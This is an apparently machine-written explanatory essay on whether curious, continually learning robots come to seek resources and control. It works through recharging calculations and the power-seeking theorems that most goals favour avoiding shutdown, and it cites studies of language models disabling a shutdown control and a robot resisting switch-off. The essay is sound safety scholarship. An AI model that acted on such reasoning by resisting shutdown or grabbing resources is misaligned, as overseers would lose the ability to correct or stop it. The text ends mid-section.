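# Do curious, continually learning robots and simulated agents come to seek resources and control?

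## The question, and what would count as an answer

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The instrumental goals usually proposed are energy, survival and control over the surroundings. Most writing on the hypothesis concerns imagined machines far more capable than people or, more recently, language models that work at a computer terminal. A narrower question, which experiments can address, is whether the hypothesis holds for robots and simulated agents that explore out of curiosity and never stop learning.

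### Two claims joined by one word

In an early statement of the idea, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a set of "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the word doesn't imply an inner urge. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses a chess robot to illustrate the argument. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own measure. The argument for acquiring resources is that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost every goal.

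Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording. Some instrumental values are convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims that "implying" connects. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those things. Thorstad points out that money would help a philosopher with many aims, but it does not follow that the philosopher would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because the philosopher also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger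 claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A robot that hoards charge would support Goal Pursuit but not this stronger claim.

Even Goal Realization is harder to establish than it seems. A strategy has to serve most goals better than the alternatives would, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a simple example: a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. The power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove mathematically that some strategies do beat the alternatives for most goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models, treats convergence as a conditional thesis and cites philosophical work arguing that agents with different goals may just as naturally diverge in their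 intermediate strategies.

An agent could develop Goal Pursuit in two ways. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would serve their goals, which suggests that an agent could reason its way to seeking a resource. Arbital describes a simpler way, in which programmers give a system more computing power, the system does better, and training then reinforces whatever the system did beforehand. The system learns to repeat those actions without understanding why they help. A robot that learns by trial and error could come to seek energy in this second way, without planning.

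### A robot with a map to make and a battery to fill

A wheeled robot has the job of mapping an office building. It runs on a battery and can recharge in the lobby. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, would model this task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state or step. A state must include everything that affects what happens next, so here it includes the robot's position, its battery level and the rooms it has already mapped. The robot can drive to a neighbouring room or charge. It gets a reward of 1 for each room it adds to the map and 0 for everything else, including keeping its battery charged.

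A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. An agent with γ near 0 considers little beyond the next step, and as γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future come to matter almost as much as immediate ones.

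Suppose the robot has enough charge for two more steps and plenty of rooms still to map. It can map two rooms and then run out of power permanently, which is worth 1 + γ. Or it can use both steps to reach the charger and fill up, earning nothing, and then map ten rooms before the battery runs out again, which is worth γ² + γ³ + … + γ¹¹. With γ at 0.9, mapping immediately is worth 1.9 and charging first is worth about 5.3. With γ at 0.5, mapping immediately is worth 1.5 and charging first about 0.5. The two options are equal when γ is near 0.71. Charging itself earns no reward in either case, so whether a well-trained robot charges depends on how much weight γ gives to future rewards.

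People who want a map set the robot's reward for finding new rooms. An intrinsic reward, by contrast, is one the agent computes from its own experience, and a curiosity reward is an intrinsic reward for novelty, prediction error or information gained about how the world works. The mapping robot might earn a curiosity reward whenever its camera shows something it failed to predict. A flat battery would stop the robot earning this reward too, as long as the building still contained things it could not predict.

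Engineers usually train a policy and then stop changing it. In continual learning, the robot keeps adjusting its policy for as long as it acts. Much training also relies on resets. For example, someone might carry the robot back to the lobby every evening and recharge its battery. With resets, a robot whose battery runs out at noon loses only the afternoon. Without them, it may lose everything that would have come after, so it has more reason to keep its battery charged.

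### What a body adds

An embodied agent's actions have physical consequences, whether or not the engineer writes them into the problem. Driving draws current and wears the motors and bearings, and a robot that tips down a stairwell may reach an irreversible state, one from which it can never get back to some earlier states.

In a simulation, the agent faces only the limits that the programmer builds in. A simulated battery runs down only if somebody coded it to, the computation that picks the agent's actions uses none of the agent's resources, and a reset takes one line of code. The programmer also decides which objects help with which goals, and can build convergence into the world without noticing. Tests of software agents have related gaps. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven realistic office-computing tasks, each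 with an official route and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. They note that their test worlds lack live users, lasting institutions, long-running memory, other agents, and irreversible outside consequences. Simulated mazes usually lack these too.

General models already run whole robots. Google DeepMind (2026) announced one that adapts to an unfamiliar robot body with a few hours of data. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a general vision-language model to direct a humanoid around a kitchen it had never seen, with no further policy learning. Some fleets do learn after deployment, from success at tasks that people set. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared a policy that reached an average success rate of 95 per cent, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes shared learning across 96 robots.

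### Four reasons to be at the charger

Suppose the night guard finds the mapping robot at the charger every evening. We could infer very little about the hypothesis from this alone, because at least four causes would look the same to the guard. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise use their label for instrumentally convergent behaviour to describe a type of action, without implying a particular cause.

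1. Charging is a side effect. The lobby joins the building's two wings, the robot crosses it all day, and the charger's contacts happen to lie on the way.
2. Charging is a means. The robot goes there because a full battery lets it map more rooms.
3. Charging earns reward directly. An engineer added a small bonus for docking, to speed up training.
4. The robot has come to value charging for its own sake. It learned to charge when charging was useful, and it still goes out of its way to charge now that charging brings it neither reward nor rooms.

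Charging is instrumental convergence in the strict sense only if it is a means to another goal and appears under many different goals. Convergence may later lead agents to value something for its own sake. Arbital gives the example of human curiosity, which evolution presumably favoured because knowledge was useful, though people now want to know things even when the knowledge has no use. The same article warns against inferring such a drive from behaviour alone, since everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket but hardly any of them enjoy buying tickets.

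### Tests that separate them

The sharpest of the available tests comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, who define what it is for an agent to intend an outcome. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would make some other action just as good. Their example of a side effect is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Guarantee Bob the money and he no longer has a reason to light the fire. Guarantee the destruction of the car and he lights it all the same. So Bob intended the payout and not the damage to the car. The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

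expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with the outcome held as it would be under π

It adds that no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would do. Without that condition, irrelevant side effects could slip in alongside the real reason.

The mapping robot passes this test with γ at 0.9. Charging first is worth about 5.3. If the battery were sure to fill up after two steps regardless, continuing to map would be worth 1.9 plus the same 5.3, or about 7.2, so the robot would do better to skip the trip to the charger. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a coffee-fetching robot that acquires beans, works the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off. If any of those steps were sure to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so all three count as intended means.

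In practice, the experimenter makes the behaviour useless and checks whether it stops. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent that had only experienced that placement, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running right. An agent with experience of coins in many places did change course. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. The rules permitted a shortcut in two versions of their tasks, but it helped in only one. The models took the shortcut in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped and about 0.5 per cent when it did not. The opposite change had a larger effect. Use of the shortcut rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 when the researchers forbade it but blocked the official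 route.

That is good evidence that the behavior is a means to an end within one task. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish convergence, which is a claim about many final goals. To test convergence, the experimenter has to change the goal, for example by having the mapping robot learn to deliver parcels, count windows, or seek out camera images it fails to predict, and then check whether it still charges.

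Another test is to shorten the horizon. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, and the charging calculation also depends on how much later rewards count. After retraining with γ lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, a robot that charged as a means to later reward should stop charging. One that charged for a docking bonus should change much less, because the bonus arrives almost at once.

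The remaining test is to remove any reward for the behaviour itself, because some intrinsic rewards are given directly for control. The main one is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. We learn nothing about convergence when an agent gathers control under such a reward, because it is doing what it was rewarded for.

| Why the robot charges | New goal | Battery always full | Lower γ | No reward for charging |
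|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of its route | Stops if the new route avoids the lobby | Continues | Depends on the route | Nothing to remove |
| Means to mapping | Continues if the new goal also needs a charged battery | Stops | Stops below the break-even point | Continues |
| Direct reward for docking | Continues while the bonus lasts | Continues | Little change | Stops |
| Valued for its own sake | Continues | Continues | Little change | Continues |

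Charging as a side effect of the robot's route and placing a lasting value on charging can look the same in this table if the new route also crosses the lobby, where the charger is. Moving the charger to the basement distinguishes the two, because only a robot that values charging will make the detour.

The entries also assume that the robot has had time to adjust, which is the main practical difficulty. A robot with a fixed policy may keep visiting the charger after its battery has stopped running down, even though it learned the habit only because charging was useful. A continual learner should eventually drop the habit, but an experimenter who stops watching after a day could mistake slow unlearning for a lasting value. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches an agent's actual reasons only if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only for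 a strict gain, conditions that no robot with finite experience fully meets.

An intervention can also change more than the experimenter intended. Ward and colleagues report that the language model GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that it had translated the text in order to teach the user. Changing the reading on a robot's battery gauge could mislead an experimenter in the same way, if the policy had come to use a low reading as a cue for something other than charging.

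A negative result, such as a small robot ignoring its charger, is only weak evidence against Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions, which were about very capable systems. It is stronger evidence against the more modest claim that ordinary trial and error is enough to produce resource-seeking, provided that charging would have benefited the robot and that it had the chance to learn this.

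## Why most goals favour states with more options

The mapping robot had one goal, and a short calculation showed whether charging served it. Convergence is a claim about far too many goals to check one at a time. A family of mathematical results instead gives the share of possible goals for which a given action would be best in a fixed world.

### Three ways for a game to end

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it at once. If it goes right, it can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. An agent can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in six possible orders.

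| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Of the six ways to assign the three utilities to death, the apple and the cherry, two make death best and four make survival best. The particular numbers don't matter, as long as one is the highest. If an assignment makes death best, swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the agent prefer the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the agent prefer the apple. So every assignment that favours dying has two counterparts that favour staying alive, and with a hundred kinds of fruit it would have a hundred. This holds even if the agent has no fear of death, because surviving can lead to two outcomes and dying leads to only one.

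### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already applied this kind of count to Markov decision processes. They wanted a measure of how well placed an agent is before anyone knows its goal. Some philosophers define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turn that definition into a formula:

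Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, V\*(s) is the highest expected return any policy could earn from s, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is roughly the average reward per future step for an agent that acts optimally for whichever reward function it is given.

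The main example is a junction with three exits. One shuts the agent down permanently, and the other two lead left and right into separate rooms that it can never leave. Past its entrance, each room has two spots. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. In the left room, it can stay at the lower spot but must leave the upper one after every visit.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same random reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle at the better of two spots, and the larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average. The lower spot in the left room has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is between the other two values because an agent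 that prefers the upper spot can be there only every other step.

These figures depend on the distribution of goals used to compute the average. If every reward function in that distribution rewarded only being shut down, shutdown would be the most powerful state in this world. Turner and colleagues therefore needed results that hold across different distributions of goals.

### Two theorems about options

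We can describe an agent's options by its visit distributions. A visit distribution records how often the agent will be in each state under a given policy, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the policy. One state has at least as many options as another if its set of visit distributions contains a copy of the other's, possibly after some pairs of states swap names. The right room contains a copy of the left room because the agent can do anything on the right that it can do on the left. On the right, it can also stay at the upper spot.

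The first theorem is that if one state has more options than another in this sense, it has at least as much power under most reward functions. The second theorem covers two actions that lead into separate regions the agent cannot reach any other way. If the first region contains a copy of the second, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal under most reward functions. Both theorems hold at every discount factor.

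The proofs use the same swap as the fruit example. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the matching spots makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

In the junction world, the second theorem covers the choice between left and right but not the choice between either room and shutdown. Shutdown gives the same reward at every step from the first, whereas an agent that enters a room must pass through the entrance before it reaches a spot where it can stay. Neither room therefore contains an exact copy of shutdown, and an agent with a low γ might shut down simply because the entrances give little reward.

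Optimal agents don't necessarily seek power, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In another small world, going north leaves three final resting places within reach, while going north-east leaves only two of those three. For an agent that barely discounts the future, north has a power of 3/4 and north-east 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal two times in three, because the best resting place is that often one of the two it leads to, and going north first would be a detour. Similarly, a full battery might raise a robot's average prospects over all possible errands, yet going to the charger could be a needless detour for most of them.

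### A life with no set end

An agent that runs indefinitely can maximise its average reward per step over its whole life, which corresponds to γ = 1. This average depends only on the pattern the agent finally settles into, not on the rewards it earns on the way there. In the junction world, five patterns are worth considering: staying shut down, staying at the lower spot on the left, alternating between the two spots on the left, and staying at either of the two spots on the right.

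Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to settle in the larger of two sets of patterns if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. These agents therefore tend not to settle in any one particular state, such as shutdown. An agent that enters shutdown can never reach the other states, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. The size of that majority depends on the environment. In the junction world, with independent random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown is still the best choice about 24 per cent of the time. In Pac-Man, where a surviving player can reach thousands of patterns, shutdown would be best far less often.

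This result applies more widely than the second theorem because matching sets of patterns can arise without careful construction, as in a building with three similar rooms. It also suits robots that face irreversible choices, such as whether to drive near a stairwell. However, it concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot may idle in the middle of a room for an hour, but it tends not to stay there forever.

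The theorems establish less about resources than the word "power" suggests. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents, but they don't prove it. For a robot that nobody will rescue, a flat battery is a kind of shutdown, so the average-reward result gives it a reason under most goals to keep its battery from running out, but no reason to hoard more charge than that requires.

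### What "most" counts

A permutation of a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states. By "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues mean that, for any reward function you start with, a claim holds for at least as many of its permutations as it fails for. They compare this to a vote in which every permutation has one vote, and they add that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. Designers, such as those building a floor-cleaning robot, usually try to choose a good reward function rather than picking one at random.

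The theorems therefore do not show how most agents that people build will behave. Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, inferring that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most goals conflict with ours. This treats the share of goals that conflict with ours as the probability that an agent will have such a goal. The two are the same only if the process that gives agents their goals favours no permutation over any other.

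Turner and Tadepalli show that the count also applies to suboptimal agents if they are retargetable, meaning that a change to the reward changes which outcome the agent brings about. If each goal that leads to death has n separate counterparts that lead to survival, the goals that lead to survival outnumber the others by at least n to 1. "Most" still refers to permutations.

### A reward that fades as the agent learns

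Turner and colleagues mention intrinsic motivation as one reason we might not know exactly what reward an agent will optimise. They also note that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. But their theorems assume that each state has a fixed reward, so they fit a curious agent badly. A reward for prediction error depends on what the agent has already seen, so an unfamiliar storeroom might give a large reward on the first visit and almost none on the fiftieth.

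The usual remedy is to make the agent's history part of the state. "Storeroom, never seen" and "storeroom, seen 49 times" then become two states, each with its own fixed reward. This satisfies the assumption, but it makes the count much less informative. The permutations now include goals unlike curiosity, such as one that rewards the fiftieth look at a storeroom more than the first, and each counts equally. Even if nine permutations in ten favoured survival, curiosity could be among the rest. The only way to find out is to calculate what survival is worth under the curiosity reward itself.

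The average-reward result has another problem when the state includes the agent's history, because an agent that never forgets can then never return to an earlier state. Either it has infinitely many states, which the theorems rule out, or it eventually stops learning. If it can learn everything about its world, its curiosity reward eventually falls to zero everywhere. Its long-run average is then zero whether it wanders the building forever or is switched off, so an agent that maximises average curiosity reward would be indifferent to shutdown. An agent that discounts the future would still prefer to stay on while it had something left to learn, as would an average-reward agent in a world that always held new surprises.

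Another approach is to freeze the curiosity reward at one moment and apply the theorems to the frozen reward. But an agent that optimised it might go to the storeroom and stay there permanently, which is the opposite of what curiosity is meant to produce.

An option gives a learner little practical control if the learner is unlikely to discover it. Turner and colleagues imagine a world with 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, the agent can easily reach two final states. On the right, nearly every action leads to the same final state, while one action leads to a second and one other to a third. The right side has more options, and so more formal power, but an agent exploring at random would almost certainly never find the second or third state, so in practice it has more control on the left.

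To allow for this, Turner and colleagues define a second version of power, which uses the best policies the agent has learned instead of optimal ones. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five. A continual learner can therefore gain power without moving, by learning what its actions do. It may also have good reason to prefer a familiar corridor to a wing that has more rooms but doors it can't yet open.

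### Trained agents and an unfamiliar off switch

Even with a fixed reward, a trained agent may pursue something other than the reward used in training. Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewards adjust an agent's network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will try to maximise reward in new situations. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what it was trained for.

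Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, adapt the counting argument to this case. They consider all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For CoinRun, these include rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They assume that training gives the agent one of these goals at random. The agent then reaches a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down and the others do not.

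Rewards for states that the agent never saw in training can change without affecting how it behaved there. Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to make a swap. Shutdown pays its reward once, so choosing it is worth

γ · r(shutdown)

A state that the agent can keep returning to pays repeatedly, so a policy of returning to it is worth at least

γ · r(return) · V

where V is the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. V rises without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that γ is high enough to make V greater than 1, and that shutdown is nevertheless the best choice. Then r(shutdown) must be greater than r(return). Exchange the two rewards, and returning becomes worth more than shutting down.

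Each state the agent can keep returning to in this way provides a different swap. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine, that is at least 90 per cent. The share can rise as γ increases, because more states then pass the test.

This is a mathematical proof that relies on demanding conditions, which Krakovna and Kramar list: the agent learns a goal, the goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, γ is high, and the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. The last condition excludes most ordinary robots, which meet a new off switch in a building they otherwise know well. It is especially hard to meet in continual learning, where every state the agent visits becomes part of its training.

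The result also depends on how one models shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown once, while Turner and colleagues let it repeat for ever. If it repeats, a state that the agent can revisit only every tenth step might still be worth less than shutdown after the swap. The argument would then work reliably only for states where the agent can remain.

### Dreamland, and goals that an agent could easily have had

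Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different premise from the one that worries people. Resistance to shutdown would explain why an agent bent on disempowering humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to disempower anyone. An agent that keeps its options open might use them to benefit humanity or save whales. Turner and colleagues can fairly reply that they offered the step from options to resources as a conjecture. The objection also has less force against the modest claim that robots would keep themselves charged, since a robot needs some charge to have any options, but it fully applies to the claim that they would stockpile batteries or take them from one another.

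Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Only harmless internal processes happen there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Anyone who accepts this conclusion could easily solve shutdown avoidance by offering agents a Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that reply gives up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

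The second reply can be defended if we count two states as separate options only when some of the goals under consideration distinguish between them. If every such goal gives all of Dreamland the same reward, Dreamland is one option, just as shutdown is, and the theorem no longer shows that most goals favour it. But we would then have to apply the same test to the thousands of possible endings in Pac-Man, and justify our list of goals. In a simulation, the programmer's list of states determines by default what counts as a separate state. A robot with a camera has no such list, so a small change in the light could count as a new state or as no change.

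The third objection is the most damaging to any prediction. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad imagines an agent in the junction world that values shutdown at 3, the two spots on the left at 2 each and the two on the right at 1 each. This agent will shut itself down. Most permutations of its values would lead it to do something else, but that is relevant to this agent only if it could easily have had those other values. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one.

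Krakovna and Kramar's proof is the best available answer because it considers only the permutations that training leaves open, rather than all of them. An agent could easily have had different values for a shutdown choice that never came up in training. The answer is only partial because Krakovna and Kramar assume, without showing, that training picks among the remaining goals at random. Real training methods might favour simple goals, or goals that resemble the intended one. Researchers could test this by training many agents and seeing which goals they acquire.

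### Random desires in place of random rewards

Even if goals are random, the result depends on what they are about. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assigns random desires to entire courses of events, including the agent's own actions. An agent might then care about how it gets something as well as about getting it. For example, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

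Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. Three biases remain, however, so this result does not entirely rule out instrumental convergence.

An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility tends to be moderate because it averages outcomes the agent likes with outcomes it doesn't, while the utility of a sure thing can be extreme. With three or more acts to choose from, the sure thing is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

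The agent is also biased towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose it is offered one prize a day, and each day it can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and random desires, the first is the favourite only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait. This is the same counting argument as in the fruit example, and on this point Gallow's results agree with those of Turner and colleagues.

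But an agent may risk its survival to get more choices. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to further choices. A robot might likewise risk a steep ramp because there are more rooms at the top. Keeping options open can conflict with staying alive in a building with ramps, while the two usually go together in the junction world, where the only way to lose options is to shut down or take the smaller room.

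The third surviving bias is towards preserving one's current desires. If an agent's desires change, its later choices will follow the new desires and may not serve its present ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A curious agent wants whatever it can't predict, and that desire stays the same when its interest in the storeroom fades, so the case does not clearly illustrate either view.

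Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Two biases that Gallow does find, towards leaving less to chance and towards having more choices later, might conflict for an exploring robot, since entering an unknown wing of a building leaves a lot to chance but also offers many later choices.

### How much power is within reach

Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful, but so is anything else you can have without giving anything up, such as free birthday candles. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies with a definition that doesn't mention the agent's ends. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible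 outcomes.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a general-purpose resource such as energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The agent would even give something up or accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there, so the result is more than a matter of definition. The result also supplies part of the link between options and resources that Thorstad found missing, although Tarsney acknowledges that no real resource helps with every goal.

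Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices correctly for every kind of random goal. The proof compares two positions with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

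An agent that wants only to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that can be satisfied by only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which position gives more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and reasoning about power in general cannot settle that.

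The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get what it wants whether it is easy or hard to please, so almost every goal favours having such power, and many would justify large sacrifices to gain it. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most useful for predicting behaviour when near-absolute power is within reach. It may be of little use in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things.

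Tarsney has superhuman AI in mind, but whether an agent meets the condition depends on the outcomes in the model, so a very simple agent can meet it in a very small world. In a maze with twenty squares, no opponents and a key that opens every door, an agent holding the key can go wherever it likes. Nearly any goal that concerns where it ends up will favour getting the key, as long as the trip takes little time or energy. A wheeled robot in an office has much less control over its outcomes. Charging takes time it could spend mapping, each trip wears its motors, and it can't control when people close doors.

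## Curiosity as a reward, and why it can make survival worthwhile

How much a curious agent gains by surviving depends on the formula the engineer chooses for its curiosity reward. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in fruit flies, uses seven of the many curiosity methods available. Most curiosity methods build on novelty, prediction error or information gain.

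### Three formulas and an unopened door

The simplest formula rewards novelty, using a count of how often the agent has been in each state. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define it as

r = −log( N(s) / N(all) )

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and N(all) is the number of visits to all states together. A rarely visited state gives a large reward.

A reward for prediction error requires the agent to have a model that predicts what it will observe next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write it as

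r = −log p( φ(x′) | x, a )

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation and φ(x′) is a compressed description of x′, called its features. The agent gets a larger reward when its model gave a low probability p to the features it then observed. In their experiments, Burda and colleagues used the squared difference between the predicted and actual features as the reward, which is equivalent if the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

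Information gain depends on how much the agent learns. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as a fall in uncertainty:

r = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an agent thinks that n possibilities are equally likely, H is log n.

Suppose a robot has visited an office kitchen 99 times and has never opened the door next to it. It can predict the kitchen perfectly. It believes that the other room contains one of eight objects, each equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards come out in bits:

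| Next visit | Novelty | Prediction error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 100th time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New room, first time | 6.6 | 3 | 3 |
| New room, second time | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas send the robot through the new door. The rewards for prediction error and information gain end after one look, because the object stays where it is. But the novelty reward falls slowly, and it never disappears as long as the robot keeps visiting both rooms. If the robot divides its time equally between them, each visit earns 1 bit forever, even though there is nothing left to learn.

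### When a curious robot needs its charger

We can repeat the earlier charging calculation with information gain as the only reward. The robot has two steps of charge left, γ is 0.9, and each unopened room is worth 3 bits. With ten rooms left, opening two and then running out of charge is worth 5.7 bits. Charging first and then opening all ten is worth about 15.8 bits, so the robot charges.

With only two rooms left, opening them immediately is still worth 5.7 bits, but charging first is worth only 4.6, so the robot should open both doors and let its battery die. With three or more rooms left, it should charge first. The choice depends on how much the robot still has to discover. Multiplying every room's value by the same number doesn't change which option is worth more.

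Charging is therefore a temporary means of satisfying curiosity. This suggests a test that was not part of the earlier comparison of reasons for charging. A robot that charges in order to learn should lose interest in the charger as it runs out of things to learn, while a robot that earns a docking bonus or the count-based novelty reward should not.

Information gain must run out if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. Each step's gain is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it, so the total gain is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. Ten rooms with 3 bits of uncertainty each can yield at most 30 bits. When the simulated information-seeker built by Aslanides and colleagues had nothing left to learn, it wandered at random because every action had the same value.

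The calculation also assumes that a dead robot earns zero and a living one never earns less. Suppose an engineer subtracts 4 bits from every step to discourage dawdling. Opening a new room now earns −1 bit, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. The same problem arises for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that rescaling and shifting AIXI's rewards can turn it from suicidal to dogmatically self-preserving. In an ordinary task without death, the same change would not alter the best policy.

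### Death as a trip back to the start

Burda and colleagues carried out the first large study of agents with no reward except curiosity. They rewarded agents for prediction error in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong and a simulated four-legged robot. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to assess how the agents played.

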